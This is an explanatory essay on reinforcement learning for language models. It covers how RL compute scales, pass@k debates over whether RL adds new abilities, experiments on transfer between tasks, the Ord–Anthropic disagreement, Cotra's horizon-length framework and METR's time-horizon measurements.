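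Pretraining affects how much RL compute can achieve. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models pretrained on more games played better at the start of RL and also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. The team saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. If the pattern holds for the largest models, a shortage of good pretraining text would slow progress from RL as well.

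The same experiments suggest that a small compute budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. For the models with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. These are tiny board-game models, so the exact percentages should not be applied to language models.

RL compute started from a low base and has grown very fast. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Two tenfold increases from DeepSeek's level would bring RL compute to almost four times pretraining compute. Developers can't keep multiplying RL's share for long, and after that RL compute can grow only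 as fast as the total compute budget. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore come from a one-time increase in RL's share, which forecasters should not extrapolate.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Because an update needs at least one success to reinforce, reinforcement learning might only make a model better at what it could already do. Researchers test this by comparing the trained model with its base model, meaning the same model before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with success rate p, the chance is

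pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. The trained model can be ahead with one attempt and behind with many, as in this invented case with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts per problem. Yang recounts that, on two mathematics benchmarks, just 0–1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not by the base model with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning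 had added no reasoning that the base models could not already produce.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports a training run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. One run is weak evidence for such a general claim. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves unreliably. Training commits the model to one approach and can suppress the occasional attempts that would have worked.

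#### Longer training and better checks

One reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. But Cheng and colleagues saw gains in a run of only 200 steps. On BoxNet, a planning task their base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics benchmarks, however, pass@1024 fell. Such gains tend to appear where the base model does badly, so training length is probably not the whole explanation.

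Another reply is that pass rates over many attempts can mislead, because a model may eventually reach the right answer by faulty reasoning or luck. Many of these studies use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the reasoning as well as the final answer, and Cheng and colleagues note that this can change which model comes out ahead. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also cautions against treating these pass rates as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

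Random guessing makes the base models' advantage on AIME look larger than it is. It doesn't fully explain the advantage, because it would help the trained model too if that model's answers varied as much. Guessing also has little effect on tasks such as coding, where a wrong program seldom passes all the tests.

#### What changes inside the answers

Studies from late 2026 examine the sources of the gains more closely. Yang compared 20 published models with the models they started from, and split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means reaching an answer within the length limit. Reliability means being right more often once finished. Reach is the drop, from the starting model to the trained one, in problems that the model gets wrong in all eight attempts.

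Under tight length limits, 82% of the change came from trained models finishing more of their answers. With a higher limit, the starting models also solved most of those problems. Where the limit was already high enough, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach, the ability to solve problems the starting model could not, never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and confirmed just 3.5% of them as gains in reach.

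The small figure is more striking because a problem counted as out of reach after only eight failures. But Yang included only problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts, so the measure misses any new ability on problems where that model reached its length limit. The starting models had also already learned to reason at length, so reinforcement learning had less to add.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write the answers to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was steered at the right moments.

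However, it did not identify those moments on its own. Power sampling, which makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely, brought no consistent gain on AIME, so reinforcement learning had done more than strengthen the model's existing tendencies. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model, which suggests that better choices need not reduce variety.

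Chess gives a clearer view because each position has a limited set of legal moves, and researchers can estimate how likely the model is to choose each one. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves on these puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 improved so little.

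#### Why the answer depends on the number of attempts

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so a base model could in principle produce nearly any proof, given enough attempts. Training that raises the success rate on a problem from one in a billion to one in two only changes the probabilities, but it lets the user get an answer that was previously unobtainable in practice. Cheng and colleagues prove that such changes can increase the number of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts without adding any new strategy.

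Small shifts can also build on each other. A problem that a model solves in 0.1% of attempts is nearly useless for training. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to 5%, more than half of the groups of attempts become useful, and the model can learn from the problem directly. Repeating this over many levels of difficulty could take a model far beyond its base model. AlphaGo Zero did something similar, though it also used search to improve its moves.

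The published comparisons provide little evidence about how far frontier models can improve in this way. Most use models with 32 billion weights or fewer and modest amounts of training, and outsiders cannot repeat them on the newest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic without access to the base models. For now, the comparisons support only a narrower expectation that, on problems close to those in training, extra RL compute reliably makes models succeed often where they used to succeed occasionally, and has much less effect where they almost never succeed.

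## Experiments on transfer between kinds of task

The breadth of a takeoff depends partly on how much training on one kind of task helps with others. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested this on small open models. Training on easy tasks helped a great deal with harder tasks in the same setting. When models were trained in one setting and tested in another, the results ranged from large gains to clear losses.

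### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer from task A to task B, researchers need three scores on B: the base model's score, the score after training on A, and the score after training on B itself. The transfer ratio compares the two gains:

T(A→B) = (score on B after training on A − base score on B) / (score on B after training on B − base score on B)

A ratio of 1 means that training on A helped with B as much as training directly on B did. A ratio of 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative ratio means that it made performance on B worse.

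Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, provide the scores for an example. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights to act in five simulated environments. In WebShop, the model must find and buy a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with the help of a search engine. The larger model scored 28.59 on WebShop before training, 47.07 after training on SearchQA, and 86.50 after training on WebShop. The transfer ratio from SearchQA to WebShop is therefore

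(47.07 − 28.59) / (86.50 − 28.59) = 18.48 / 57.91 ≈ 0.32

Training on SearchQA, a question-answering task, improved the model's performance at shopping about a third as much as training on shopping did. This may be because, in the recorded attempts, the untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

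The ratio is unreliable when direct training brings only a small gain, and meaningless when direct training fails. Researchers also can't calculate it for tasks that nobody can train on directly, which matter most for the breadth of a takeoff. For those tasks, they have to compare the model with something else, such as a skilled person.

### Harder tasks and unfamiliar environments

Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, according to how often the untrained 7-billion-weight model solved them. They then trained models on the easy tasks alone and tested them on the hard ones. In a separate experiment, they trained a model in one environment and tested it in the other four. Besides WebShop and SearchQA, they used TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (following instructions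 in a grid world). Their scores for the larger model give these transfer ratios:

| Test environment | From easy to hard tasks in the same environment | From the four other environments |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.94 | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| SearchQA | 0.64 | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| TextCraft | 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| ALFWorld | 0.93 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| BabyAI | 0.94 | 0.27 to 0.61 |

Within an environment, training on easy tasks was nearly as useful as training on hard ones. The untrained model already solved between 10% and 48% of the hard tasks, depending on the environment, so they were not extremely hard. But the smaller model solved only 2.3% of the hard TextCraft tasks before training. It reached 49.4% after training on easy tasks and 42.2% after training on hard ones. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

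The median of the 20 ratios between environments is about 0.09. The average gain in an unfamiliar environment was 3.4 points, compared with 41 points from direct training.

Some of the failures had more to do with the interface than with planning. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that a model trained there came to depend on the list. Its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. ALFWorld, which was hard to transfer to, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, so a model that doesn't know the right commands gets no hint about what to try.

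The researchers also trained models in two of the five environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training generally worked as well as it would have on its own, and the models forgot little. For example, a model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.50 on TextCraft, against 80.88 for a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Training on all five environments in turn worked about as well as mixing them. Developers could therefore give one model a wide range of abilities by adding environments one after another, even without much transfer between them.

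Corecraft, a 2026 project that trains agents in a simulated workplace, reports that the agents also improved on tasks outside it. Its maker sells such environments and so has a commercial interest in the result.

### Between mathematics, code and other subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *Breaking Barriers*. They tested 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and fact-checking). On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others.

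These averages are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem. Eight of the 18 models did worse than their starting models even in the domains they were trained on, so they had no improvement to carry over. A few extreme results also strongly affect the averages, although the median model still lost about 2.5 points outside its training domains. And the models differed in data, algorithms and settings, any of which could have caused the losses.

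To remove these differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at knowledge-intensive tasks. Overall, it gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Both times, the change in mathematics was about 5 points better than the change elsewhere, but whether the training helped or harmed other subjects depended on the starting model.

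The average reward of the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions rose by 71% during training, and the copy got better at mathematics, but it did worse than the starting model on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Getting better at one set of factual questions evidently doesn't always improve performance on another set in the same category.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the reasoning is. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and used another model to label each step of its reasoning as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in two domains, P and Q, with a measure called the Jeffreys divergence:

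J(P, Q) = Σ (P_i − Q_i) ln(P_i / Q_i)

P_i and Q_i are the shares of steps of type i in the two domains, and J is 0 when the two mixes of steps are identical. J was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks. This ordering fits the finding that mathematics and code help each other.

However, J is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge-intensive training helped with mathematics but not the reverse. The average divergence among the knowledge-intensive benchmarks was also only 0.19, about the same as between mathematics and code, yet training transferred poorly among them. This is probably because a medical question depends on medical facts, which a model cannot learn by practising financial reasoning.

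#### A more favourable result for mathematics

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) found much more transfer from mathematics than *Breaking Barriers* did, although two of them worked on both papers. They trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries), then tested each version on the other three domains.

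Their results are guaranteed minimum scores rather than ordinary averages. For a test with m problems and n attempts at each, with scores from 0 to 1, the guarantee is

true score ≥ measured score − (1 + 1/√n) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each and δ = 5%, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points. The guarantee covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the test.

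Even after this deduction, the trained models beat the base model in nine of the 12 combinations of training and test domain. Training on mathematics transferred best and raised scores in every other domain, with the largest gain in general knowledge (25.9 points). Transfer to mathematics was weak, and training on Text-to-SQL left the guaranteed mathematics score 4.0 points below the base model's.

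Different tests may account for much of the conflict with *Breaking Barriers*. Zhu and colleagues' general-knowledge test includes science questions, and practice in mathematics helps more with science than with law. An answer also counts only if the model puts it in a marked box, as models do in mathematics training, so some of the 25.9-point gain may come from learning the format. Format is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because general-knowledge scores also rose after training on programming and Text-to-SQL, which do not use the box.

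To obtain a useful guarantee in the training domain, the researchers had to compress each training update as far as possible. They first trained a teacher model with RLVR, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. For mathematics, the whole update was 7,726 bits, or less than a kilobyte. An update that small cannot contain much new knowledge of medicine or history, so it must mostly change how the model uses what it learned in pretraining. This agrees with the AIME experiments, in which changing a few per cent of the tokens recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

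### From checkable answers to open conversation

The experiments described so far tested transfer between tasks with checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* is more relevant to work that is hard to judge, because it also tests open-ended conversation. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied the prompts and the type of reward separately. The table compares RLVR on mathematics with training on chat requests scored by a reward model. Each row gives the ratio for transfer from the other kind of training.

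| Benchmark | Base model | RLVR on mathematics | Reward model on chat | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 0.93 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.61 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 0.45 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 0.71 |

RLVR on mathematics improved conversation but left a large gap, which more checkable data did not close. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many automatically checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

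Changing one factor at a time helps explain the gap. Replacing the check with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by only 4.4 points with the mathematics prompts, compared with 12.7 points with questions from many subjects. Most good answers to a competition problem differ little apart from the result, so a reward model has little else to reward, but a request for advice can have many acceptable answers of very different quality.

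A language model scores the two conversation benchmarks, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences. But the gap remained when Arena-Hard's scoring adjusted for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8), so a preference for long or heavily formatted answers doesn't explain the result. In an analysis of MATH500 results, most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors and only a small part from better formatting.

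### Why the results differ

Much of the variation probably comes from the starting models. Qwen3-4B-Base had only been pretrained, so almost any reinforcement learning could teach it to answer requests properly, which helps on many benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-weight model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's answers. It had fewer easy gains left, so damage to other abilities was more likely to outweigh them.

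The effect of model size on transfer is unclear. Hu and colleagues concluded that larger models do not transfer better, but their data are too erratic to show a trend. In one family of coding models, scores outside the training domain changed by +2.6 points with 3 billion weights, −23.3 with 7 billion and +24.3 with 14 billion. (The paper's appendix gives the 7-billion figure as −38.8.) Another comparison in the same analysis used different starting models for the two sizes, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

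When Hu and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of their three domains, it gained 1.9 points in code but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 in knowledge-intensive tasks. A wider variety of tasks might still help, because a shortcut that works in one environment usually fails in others, and three domains may be too few to show the benefit. Task design also matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends environments that give the model more information to sort through and require more planning. It also finds that reasoning step by step during training helps preserve performance in unfamiliar domains, even when it does not improve results in the training domain.

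Tasks can differ in several ways, including the facts they require, the reasoning they involve and the interface the model has to use, and two tasks can be similar in one way but very different in another. Training on SearchQA helped with WebShop because both reward good searches, but it lowered scores in ALFWorld, where the model has to explore rooms using a strict set of commands.

Contamination, where test problems or close copies of them appear in the training data, can make transfer look larger or smaller than it is. If a base model saw the solution to a test problem in pretraining but rarely recalls it, reinforcement learning on another subject might make the model work more carefully and so recall the solution more often, which would look like transfer. If the base model already recalls most of the solutions, its score has little room to rise, and real transfer may not show up. Hu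 and colleagues removed overlaps between their own training and test sets, but outsiders cannot check all the pretraining data. The four main groups of experiments also relied heavily on Qwen models or models derived from them, so the same contamination could affect all four.

### What small models suggest about frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and the largest model had 32 billion. Developers of frontier models start with much stronger pretrained models and can train them in thousands of environments. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger than theirs.

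The small experiments could underestimate transfer in frontier models. A model that already knows a lot of medicine has more to gain from better reasoning than one that lacks the facts. Practice in thousands of environments might also teach habits that practice in five cannot, such as working out how an unfamiliar interface behaves. But the experiments could also overestimate transfer, because some of the gains come from teaching a base model to finish its answers or follow a format, which frontier models already do.

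The exact ratios are therefore a poor guide to frontier training. The general patterns are more likely to hold, especially that transfer is stronger between similar tasks and that rewarding correct answers does not fully teach the qualities people want in an open-ended reply. To test this at the frontier, a developer would have to leave a whole kind of work out of training, then publish the resulting model's scores alongside those of a model trained on everything. Developers have little commercial reason to do so.

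### The disagreement between Ord and Anthropic

In June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord and Anthropic disagreed about how far progress on checkable tasks extends to tasks that cannot be checked. Ord sees weaker transfer to those tasks and a lower plateau on them. The two claims have different consequences for takeoff. If transfer is weak but continues, faster progress on checkable tasks would eventually improve the other abilities too, whereas once performance reached a low plateau, more of the same training would not help, however fast it happened.

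Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* emphasizes how quickly AI is improving at research tasks. One example is CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. *When AI builds itself* also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Neither result is strong evidence against Ord's view, because a reproduced result is easy to check and METR's tasks also need a way to score success.

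Anthropic's internal figures are more relevant. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the share of open-ended problems that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could solve rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026, while the share of routine tasks it could solve rose from 65% to 90%. The gap therefore shrank from more than 45 percentage points to 14 in eight months, so if Ord's plateau exists for open-ended programming, it is not low.

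But the figures don't show whether the improvement came from transfer. Anthropic may have trained Claude directly on similar problems, using a reward model or detailed marking criteria instead of an automatic check. Open-ended programming is also much closer to checkable programming than management or law is. And the result depends on how Anthropic judged whether open-ended problems were solved, since a lenient judge could make the gap look smaller.

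Anthropic also ran an internal test of research judgement, which took difficult points in real research sessions and asked whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude "matched" the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If a match means agreeing with the researcher, the test cannot show that Claude's judgement is better. If the figures count how often Claude's choice was better, Claude was already about as good as the researcher in November. Either way, choosing one step at a known difficult point is easier than noticing that a project has gone wrong or deciding what to study.

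Anthropic considers a future in which AI remains less capable than the best human engineers, but thinks it more likely that AI will continue to speed up software engineering while people stay in control of research. The closest controlled evidence for Ord's view is the low AlpacaEval score of models trained only on checkable answers. In the same experiment, training on open-ended requests with a reward model overcame that limit. Ord could therefore be right about transfer from checkable tasks and still underestimate future models, if developers can find good enough rewards for open-ended tasks.

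## From short tasks to long ones

Even a task with a perfectly reliable check becomes harder to train on as it gets longer. Yet in about three and a half years, the best models have gone from completing software tasks that take a person four minutes to completing ones that take about a working week. They may have learned much of what they needed for the longer tasks from shorter ones.

### Why length makes training harder

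When a check returns only pass or fail, one attempt gives the training algorithm at most one bit of information. The exact amount depends on the success rate p:

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, the result of an attempt is as unpredictable as a coin toss and provides one bit of information. At 1%, it provides only 0.08 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain in advance. The maximum is one bit however long the attempt is, so the maximum per token is a thousand times lower for an attempt of a million tokens than for an attempt of a thousand.

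It is also hard to tell which steps in a long attempt caused it to succeed or fail, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model takes 500 steps to build a web application and fails because it chose the wrong database at step 12, the update discourages the other 499 steps too. Averaging over many attempts corrects such errors, but slowly. If choosing one option over another raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, a researcher would need about 400 attempts with each option to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the effect were a tenth as large, the researcher would need about 40,000 with each. Longer tasks tend to contain more decisions, each of which matters less.

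One remedy is to train a second network to estimate the chance of success partway through an attempt, much as AlphaGo Zero estimated who would win. If the estimate falls from 60% to 20% after a step, that step gets most of the blame. But the second network also has to learn from the outcomes of long attempts, and it needs many such outcomes before its estimates are any good.

Finally, each attempt at a longer task takes more time and money. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. If token use grows in proportion to human time, a 40-hour task takes about 27 million tokens, and a group of 16 attempts takes about 430 million. At 100 tokens a second, one attempt lasts three days. Running attempts in parallel doesn't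 make each one faster, so a developer who waits for each group to finish before updating the model could make only about 30 updates in three months.

### Ord's argument and the replies

Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token attempt at a reasoning problem provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token attempt provides less than 0.000001. On the longest tasks, reinforcement learning therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model practising month-long projects would get only one bit from each month of work.

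Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well anyway because it makes models very good at the tasks they practise, without making them much better at others. He recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

One reply is that some bits are far more useful than others. Ord grants that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant, while much of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The compression experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives this some support. Their whole mathematics update took up 7,726 bits, which in principle could come from 7,726 pass-or-fail attempts. At a million tokens each, that would be 7.7 billion tokens, about half a per cent of what Chinchilla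 trained on. Actual training needs many more attempts than this minimum, but the calculation shows that a low information limit need not prevent large gains when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. The limit would be a more serious obstacle if long tasks required knowledge that the model lacked.

Developers can also give more detailed feedback. A software project with 200 separate tests can return 200 results instead of one, though many of the tests will usually pass or fail together. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could carry up to 32 bits of information, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Partial credit also has to reward real progress towards the goal, which it largely failed to do in the Q programming experiment.

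A fixed inefficiency means progress takes more compute, but it doesn't necessarily slow progress down. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, another tenfold increase in compute could still bring as much improvement as the last one did. Returns would fall faster only if the inefficiency got worse, as it does when developers move to longer attempts.

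Ord makes a related argument that RL compute must grow about 10,000-fold to match the benefit of using 100 times as much compute when a model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

The most important reply is that models may not need to practice long tasks at full length to learn them. Someone who can already write functions, read error messages and plan a day's work needs much less practice than a beginner to complete a week-long project.

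### Cotra's effective horizon length

The first well-known forecast to make the cost of training depend on task length came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her formula for training compute can be written as

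C = F × H × D

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it does about as much thinking as a person does in a second. D is the number of training samples, which grows with the size of the model. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse.

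H can be much shorter than the task. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, so H is about a second even when the text is a whole book. For a company founder who learns only after five years whether a strategy worked, H could be five years. Cotra was very unsure which values would matter, and considered ranges from seconds to decades.

If F is 10¹⁴ and training takes a trillion samples, a horizon of one second requires 10²⁶ operations. A horizon of one hour requires 3.6 × 10²⁹, or 3,600 times as many, and a horizon of a 40-hour working week requires 1.4 × 10³¹.

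Models have since learned to do some week-long tasks with far fewer than a trillion week-long samples, which would amount to 40 trillion hours of work. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she found it more plausible than before that training with short horizons would be enough.

This doesn't make the horizon irrelevant, because models may still need some long samples after learning from many short ones. A simple extension of the formula separates the two:

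C = F × (H_short × D_short + H_long × D_long)

If a model trains on a trillion one-second samples, adding 100,000 week-long samples increases the compute required by only 1.4%, while adding 10 million increases it by 144%. The compute needed to master long tasks therefore depends mostly on how many long samples the model still needs, which depends on how much transfers from shorter ones.

### How METR measures time horizons

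Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure that METR now uses to track progress on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the original measurements used three sets of tasks, ranging from software actions that take seconds to research engineering that takes hours. The procedure has four steps:

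1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's average value of about 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works; a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would.

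The figures up to February 2026 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row comes from METR's November update, as Faisal (2026) describes it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
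| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Faisal reports that they now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the current rate. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR saw too few failures to determine the limit of the model's ability. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

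*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis took people's failed attempts into account. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people. Their fast times would make those tasks seem easier than they are, so horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do.

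The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell mostly within this easier range, which makes the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours, in only 14 months, more impressive.

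### Do failures come at a constant rate?

A simple explanation for why models fail at long tasks is that they have more chances to make a fatal mistake. In 2025, Ord proposed that the risk might be about the same at every moment, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. The chance of completing a task of length t would then be

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. For a success rate of 80%, t must be log₂(1/0.8) × h, or about 0.32h. The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon for every model.

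The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's older task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes (episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, 2026), but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 9% as long. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were similarly far apart, with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours (which METR later lowered to about 12) and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes.

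Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton, another analyst, fitted a more flexible formula to METR's data:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for AI systems, all significantly below 1, and about 0.37 for people. The formulas give these 80% horizons for a model with the same 50% horizon as Claude Opus 4.5:

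| Pattern of failure | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 32% | 93 minutes |
| METR's curve with its average slope (β = 0.6) | 20% | 58 minutes |
| Falling rate typical of AI (k = 0.6) | 15% | 44 minutes |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 27 minutes |
| Falling rate typical of people (k = 0.37) | 5% | 14 minutes |

The measured gap suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 fails in a somewhat more humanlike pattern than earlier models. But Hamilton's fit gave it a k close to the earlier models' k, which puzzled Ord, who suspects noise. Task lengths at very high reliability are even harder to estimate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's formula, but the two can differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length a model completes 99% of the time.

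The risk of failure might fall because an agent that gets through the early stages has understood the task, or because it can notice and repair mistakes. It might also only appear to fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 147 minutes and its 80% horizon is 22 minutes, or 15% as long. Most of its failures on short tasks come from the kind of work it is bad at, so making it better at long projects would not fix them.

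These explanations have different consequences for training. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, a model with a constant failure rate would succeed 0.1% of the time, and only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success to learn from. With k at 0.6, it would succeed 6% of the time, and about 65% of groups would be useful. Developers could then train directly on tasks well beyond a model's current horizon. But if the 6% is an average of some tasks the model nearly always solves and many it never solves, most groups would still be useless.

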